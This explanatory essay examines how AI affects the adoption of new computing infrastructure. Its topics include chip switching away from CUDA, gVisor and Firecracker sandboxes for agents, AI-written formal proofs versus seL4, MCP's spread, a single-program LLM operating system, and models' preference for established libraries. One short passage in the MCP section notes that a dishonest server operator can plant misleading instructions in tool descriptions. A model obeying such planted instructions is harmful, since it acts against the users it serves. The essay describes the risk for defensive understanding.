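Large buyers can use chips other than Nvidia's. Anthropic will take up to two gigawatts of AMD's new chips, with the first gigawatt expected in the first half of 2027, according to *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* (James, 2026). About a month after that deal, Insider Monkey's *Anthropic Bet Tens of Billions on AMD* relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic would also spend $45 billion over six years to rent Nvidia chips. The Nvidia deal doesn't show that Anthropic depends on Nvidia, because a company that could use any chip but couldn't get enough of them would also buy from every supplier.

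Meta's experience shows that even a rich company can find the change difficult. It uses chips from Nvidia and AMD as well as its own, partly to avoid depending on one supplier. But *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a paper about training models on AMD's chips, describes Meta's long history of Nvidia-specific work as an obstacle. The paper has 58 authors, more people than most companies could assign to the problem.

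Companies that use open models depend more on shared software, which sometimes supports CUDA first. Long tasks by AI agents now dominate the traffic of commercial AI services, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). These tasks can require a model to handle a million tokens at once. In *CHUNDER*, Lemphers, Twelftree and colleagues (2026) found that open models' ability to do this in practice still depended heavily on CUDA, and they built a version for AMD's chips.

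Most of the people making these predictions have a commercial interest in them. AMD wants buyers to think changing chips is easy, and it is investing up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic can get better prices if its suppliers believe it can leave them, and the three-day port also advertises its AI to investors and customers. Anthropic also plans to develop its own chip, which would require another port. Nvidia benefits when customers think leaving CUDA is risky, but it has also agreed to invest in Anthropic, so it gains from Anthropic's growth whichever chips Anthropic uses.

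The evidence fits a split market. A few laboratories that spend billions of dollars on computing can save more by moving some of their work to other chips than the move costs, so they are no longer locked in to CUDA in the strict sense. Most other users would save too little from cheaper chips to justify doing the porting themselves. They can switch once somebody has tuned a shared program such as vLLM for the models they use, so a port that one large company pays for and publishes may matter more to them than an AI agent of their own.

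AI will also improve software for Nvidia's chips. AMD says its chips took the lead in SemiAnalysis's tests within days of the MiniMax M3 model's release in 2026, but that "NVIDIA caught up fast". If AI makes tuning easy for every chip maker, buyers will base their choices more on price, hardware and supply. Nvidia could keep most of the market on those terms even if CUDA stopped protecting it.

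## How new infrastructure for AI could get adopted

Developers have proposed many new systems for running AI more safely or more cheaply, from isolated environments for AI agents to kernels backed by mathematical proofs. Most of the programs that agents depend on are Linux programs, so a system that replaced Linux outright would face the same obstacles as Plan 9. The new systems that have found users so far mostly let people keep using their existing software.

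### Replacing what lies beneath a fixed interface

An AI agent that writes code needs somewhere to run it. In an ordinary container, the code makes its system calls directly to a kernel shared by all the containers on the machine, so a serious bug in that kernel puts the data in all of them at risk.

gVisor, which Google released in 2018, puts a second kernel between the program and Linux. When a program inside gVisor opens a file, this happens:

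1. The program makes the usual Linux system call, with the usual number.
2. gVisor intercepts the call and passes it to the Sentry, a program that contains gVisor's own versions of most Linux calls.
3. The Sentry checks whether the program may use the file. If the file is outside the isolated environment, the Sentry gets access through a separate helper process.
4. The Sentry returns the result in the format that Linux would have used.

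gVisor's introduction to its security explains that the Sentry runs as an ordinary program on the Linux kernel and may make only a limited set of calls to it. The Sentry's developers wrote it in Go, which prevents many common memory errors.

They have also changed the interception in step 2. gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) describes two older methods, one that ran poorly or not at all on many rented cloud machines and one that worked everywhere but was slow. Users got the faster replacement without changing their programs, because the system calls stayed the same.

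According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, plain calculation and memory access run at full speed, and the slowdown comes from system calls, networking and files. In 2019 tests, a simple system call took at least 2.2 times as long in gVisor as in an ordinary container. A large download took 2.8 times as long, and opening and closing a file took 216 times as long in the worst case. gVisor's developers have since rewritten much of the code responsible, so current figures should be lower.

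The effect of slower system calls on a whole task depends on how much of its time the task spends in them. Suppose an agent's test run takes 60 seconds, 3 of them in system calls. If those calls take 2.2 times as long, the run takes 63.6 seconds, or 6% more. A database workload that spends half its time in system calls would take 60% longer.

Firecracker, which Amazon released the same year, runs each customer's program in a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. It uses KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, and gives each virtual machine only a few simulated devices, mainly a virtio disk and network connection. The program's system calls go to the virtual machine's own kernel, so Firecracker doesn't have to reimplement them. Amazon's engineers reported that a virtual machine starts running the customer's program in about 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB to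 the memory it is allocated.

| | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|
| What handles the program's system calls | The Sentry, a partial imitation of Linux | A real Linux kernel inside the virtual machine |
| Main cost | Slower system calls and file access | Memory and start-up time for each extra kernel |
| Services that run AI agents on it | Google's Agent Sandbox, Modal | E2B, Vercel Sandbox |

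Neither gVisor nor Firecracker had to attract developers, and most customers never decided to switch, because their cloud company changed the software beneath their programs. But both systems still depend on Linux. gVisor's Sentry normally runs on Linux, and Firecracker normally runs on Linux and has Linux inside its virtual machines too.

An operator could replace the Linux kernel in a guest virtual machine with a new kernel. Ginux, for example, already runs in virtual machines and would only have to support the programs that a particular service uses. This is an inference from how the systems work, since nobody seems to offer such a service for agents yet.

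### Starting from a proven kernel

Isolation can fail if the code that enforces it has bugs. In 2009 Gernot Heiser's group completed a proof that the C code of its kernel, seL4, does exactly what a formal specification says. A program called a proof assistant checked every step. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Much of that effort went into tools and methods, and the group estimated that proving a second kernel of the same kind would take about six person-years.

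seL4 is so short partly because it leaves out file systems, networking and most drivers, which run on top of it as separate programs. Anyone who needs Linux software can run Linux in a virtual machine on seL4. In a US military research programme, engineers did this with the mission computer of an unmanned Boeing helicopter. They first moved the existing Linux software into a virtual machine, which kept it working, and then moved the most critical parts out of Linux one at a time. Security testers who had full control of one Linux guest couldn't interfere with the rest of the system.

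seL4's guarantees don't extend to a Linux guest, because the proof covers only seL4's code. Suppose an AI agent runs in a Linux guest that holds a customer database and has a network connection. Someone who takes over that guest through a bug in Linux can read the database and send it anywhere the connection reaches. seL4 would still meet its specification, since it had given the guest access to both the data and the connection. The proof does support the claim that a second guest, with no access to the first, stays unaffected.

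The proof also assumes that the hardware works as documented, and the original version covered only one processor core. The proof does not cover secrets that leak through small differences in timing.

seL4's users tend to need few programs and have a strong reason to want isolation. The Chinese carmaker NIO uses it in vehicles, and defence companies use it in equipment that keeps secret and public networks apart. The ordinary server market, where customers expect thousands of Linux programs, has hardly adopted it.

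### The cost of proofs after October 2026

Spending twenty person-years to verify 8,700 lines of code is too expensive for nearly all software. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would change this, and that writing proofs suits language models unusually well because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again.

Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries all came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which looks for bugs by feeding programs enormous numbers of random inputs. The researchers worked in this way:

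1. They took an existing random-input test and automatically turned it into a formal statement. Instead of "no crash on the inputs we tried", it said "no crash on any input up to 64 MB".
2. Claude tried to prove the statement for the compiled program, so that a mistake by the compiler couldn't invalidate the result.
3. If the program had a bug, the statement was false and the proof couldn't succeed. Claude prepared a fix and continued.
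4. Rocq, a proof assistant, checked the finished proof.

The proofs cover 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. The proofs total about 180 million lines, 900 times the length of seL4's, but length is a poor measure of difficulty because Claude had little reason to be brief.

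Claude also proved much less than was proved for seL4. A decompression library that always returned an empty file would pass, because it never crashes. In one case Claude did prove more, that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a checked proof covers only its own specification and model of the world, and that writing these has become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells such expertise, but the zlib example supports them, because zlib already had a written specification and most software doesn't. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about these methods but still isn't very reassured to hear that a system is "formally verified", because such systems can have bugs.

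Cheaper proofs help both new and entrenched operating systems. At $200,000 per person-year, seL4's proof would have cost $4 million, or about $460 per line of code. If AI cut that by 99%, a small team could prove a new kernel of the same size for $40,000. But the 123 libraries are part of the software that Linux users already run, so proofs for them make the entrenched system safer too. Those proofs were for RISC-V, a processor type that few servers use. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof of this kind for a complete program on Linux and ordinary Intel and AMD processors.

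The Linux kernel is much harder to prove correct. It is far larger than seL4, changes constantly and does many things at once, while the programs in Claude's proofs did one thing at a time. So a small kernel should keep its advantage in provable isolation for longer than a new library keeps its advantage in safety. This is an inference, and AI proofs have improved so quickly that it may not hold for many years.

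### Entering before an installed base exists

When Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, no common standard existed for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. To connect 10 applications to 100 services, developers had to write 1,000 connectors, one for each pair. With a shared protocol, they need 110 pieces of software, one for each application and each service.

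Suppose a user asks an assistant what meetings they have tomorrow:

1. The application connects to the calendar's MCP server, a small program that sits in front of the calendar's existing interface, and the two agree on a version of the protocol.
2. The application requests a list of tools. The server returns the name of each, a description in plain language and the inputs it needs.
3. The application gives these descriptions to the AI model.
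4. The model chooses a tool, say "list_events", and supplies tomorrow's date. The application sends the request to the server and gives the model the answer.

Anthropic's competitors adopted MCP within months:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic releases MCP, with Block and Apollo among the first companies to use it |
| March 2025 | OpenAI announces support |
| April 2025 | Google DeepMind announces support |
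| May 2025 | Microsoft announces support in Windows and joins the steering committee |
| December 2025 | Anthropic gives MCP to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, which it set up with OpenAI and Block |
| January 2026 | An official extension lets tools show interactive screens inside a chat |

By December 2025 Anthropic counted more than 10,000 public MCP servers. MCP was easy for companies to adopt because a server works with a service they already run, and they didn't have to give anything up. The neutral foundation can't explain the early adoption, because OpenAI committed to MCP more than eight months before the foundation took it over. The foundation may help keep companies from leaving, since Anthropic can no longer change the rules alone.

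The first version had no standard way for a remote server to check who was calling it. The developers added one in March 2025 and reworked it in June, so that companies could use their existing login systems. Changes were still easy at that point. For example, the March version let an application send several requests in one message, and the June version removed that feature.

How hard a flaw is to fix depends on who has to act. Many applications gave the model every tool's description at the start, which took up space and cost money. In an example Anthropic published in November 2025, a different approach cut token use from 150,000 to 2,000. An application's developer can make that change alone. But MCP also originally relied on long-lived sessions, which are awkward for a service that runs across many machines. In December 2025 its maintainers published plans to remove this dependence,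 which requires changes to both applications and servers.

If such a change took four hours per server, 10,000 servers would need 40,000 hours, or about 20 person-years. AI agents could do most of the editing, but each owner still has to notice the change, test it and install it. Until they do, applications have to support both versions. Linux still has the unsafe "access" call, which suggests that old versions could survive for a long time.

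The model reads tool descriptions as ordinary text, so a dishonest server operator can put misleading instructions in them. Changing the protocol may not fix this, because a new message format won't make a model reliably ignore such instructions. Applications can limit the damage by asking the user before they act.

MCP's history suggests that people who want safety features in a similar standard, such as a record of who authorised each action, should propose them in its first months. But MCP is a single case, and Anthropic, which released it, was already a leading AI company. An unknown group with the same design might have found no users.

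### A system that needs only one program

In November 2026, the developer Alexey Fateev avoided the applications barrier by writing an operating system that runs only one program. It starts in under a tenth of a second and opens a chat with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model from Alibaba. The system takes up 24 kilobytes, and the model about 600 megabytes.

Fateev compared its speed with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, on Linux and the same AMD processor. ソフトアンテナ's *起動0.1秒でAIとチャット、24KBのアセンブリ製OS「llm.asm」が誕生* (2026) quotes these results, in tokens per second:

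| Processor threads | New system | llama.cpp on Linux | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.67 | 16.63 | 42% |
| 4 | 78.89 | 51.08 | 54% |
| 8 | 118.08 | 80.79 | 46% |
| 16 | 134.94 | 103.03 | 31% |

Amir (2026) notes in *Developer 'deletes Linux' to make AI run up to 54% faster* that about two-thirds of the improvement appears with Linux still running. Fateev also made a version of the same program that runs on Linux, and it beat llama.cpp by 18% to 36%. Fateev put the extra gain from removing Linux at about 10%, and part of that came from managing memory in larger blocks, which Linux can also do.

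Linux was also still operating the hardware in at least some of the tests, because they ran in a virtual machine on KVM.

A gain of 10% could matter to a company that spends billions on computing, but this system is far from useful to such a company. It runs on ordinary processors, while large models run on GPUs, which would need a manufacturer's driver. It takes input only from a keyboard or a serial line, so it can't serve users over a network. ai-radar.it's *Bare-Metal LLM Inference* reports that another developer, who has also run a model without an operating system, planned to add network drivers next. Adding GPU or network drivers brings back some of the work that the design avoided.

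llama.cpp also keeps improving. It has more than 1,700 contributors, and AMD (2026) says that one of its libraries makes llama.cpp process prompts up to 4.5 times as fast on AMD's server processors. That is a manufacturer's best case, and reading a prompt is a different job from writing an answer. But it shows how much speed is available to people who stay on Linux.

### AI models' preference for popular tools

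AI agents have made porting take much less work, as Claude's move to AMD's MI355X showed. But people increasingly let AI choose their tools as well as write their code, which could favour entrenched systems.

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a trading platform that must respond very quickly. They asked each model 100 times to write the initial code. Python was the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%). No model used Rust, which programmers often choose for such work.

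The models also used older libraries more often than newer ones. For web server tasks, they used Flask, which dates from 2010, in 88% of responses and FastAPI, a newer and faster-growing rival, in 9%. For data tasks, they never used Polars, a newer alternative to the standard pandas library.

Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the models' choice of programming language. When Twist and colleagues asked them which language was best for each project, the top recommendation matched the language the models had used in only 7 of the 40 combinations. Python is a reasonable choice for a first draft, though, so some of these answers may have been better than the scoring suggests.

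The eight models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now very old, and later tests give a more mixed picture. Twist and Zhang (2026) studied 26,760 code changes that AI agents submitted to existing projects. The agents used a much wider range of libraries, but only 1.3% of the changes added a new one, because the agents were mostly following choices the projects' developers had already made. In another 2026 test, by the research firm Amplifying, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the established database tool Prisma 79% of the time for JavaScript projects, while the newer Claude Opus 4.6 always chose Drizzle, a more recent rival. A preference can change completely from one model to the next, but the newer model was just as one-sided, so a third tool would still have little chance of being chosen.

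Agents can make it easier to port software to a new system, but their bias against choosing that system can still limit its adoption. An agent told to port a program to a new kernel can read the documentation and test its work, as Varankin's agents did with their FreeBSD driver, but an agent told only to build a web service will probably never consider the new kernel. Suppose people start 1,000 projects a month and would choose a new system for 20% of them if they decided for themselves. If they leave 900 of the choices to an agent that picks the new system 1% of the time, the system gets 9 of those projects and 20 of the other 100, for a total of 29 instead of 200.

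For makers of new infrastructure, getting their tools into models' training data, or into the instructions that companies give their agents, may therefore matter as much as winning over programmers. AI companies could also train models to prefer the companies' own products. Both points are inferences, since these studies measured which tools models chose and not what happened to the tools afterwards.

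### The switching example with nearly free ports

In the earlier switching example, porting the 80 missing programs cost 1,000 each, so 16,000 users had to gain 5 each to justify it. If AI cuts the cost of a port to 10, the total falls to 800 and only 160 such users are needed, so a small group of enthusiasts could pay for work that used to require a company.

The user's own decision changes less:

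| Situation | Advantage of new system | Loss from missing programs | Cost of moving | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 | 40 | 25 | −35 |
| Agents port all 80 programs | 30 | 0 | 25 | +5 |
| Agents can port only 68 of them | 30 | 6 | 25 | −1 |
| All 80 ported, and AI cuts the cost of moving | 30 | 0 | 15 | +15 |
| The same, but the old system copies features worth 20 | 10 | 0 | 15 | −5 |

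The third row matters because porting some programs requires the owner's permission as well as work. An agent can't lawfully adapt and distribute a commercial program if its owner refuses, as Google did when it blocked Microsoft's YouTube app. Twelve such programs are enough to keep this user from switching.

AI can make it easier to move to a new system by converting files and rewriting macros. It helps less with the time staff need to get used to the new system, or with the cost of supporting both systems until the last user has moved. An AI agent may need only a few pages of documentation to learn a new system, so infrastructure for agents should be easier to replace than an office desktop. Someone still has to test the new system and take responsibility if it fails.

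The last row is the problem Plan 9 faced, and AI makes it worse for newcomers because it also helps the old system's developers copy faster. A newcomer therefore needs an advantage that the old system can't easily copy. A short, proven kernel may be one, because developers can't match its shortness by adding code to Linux.
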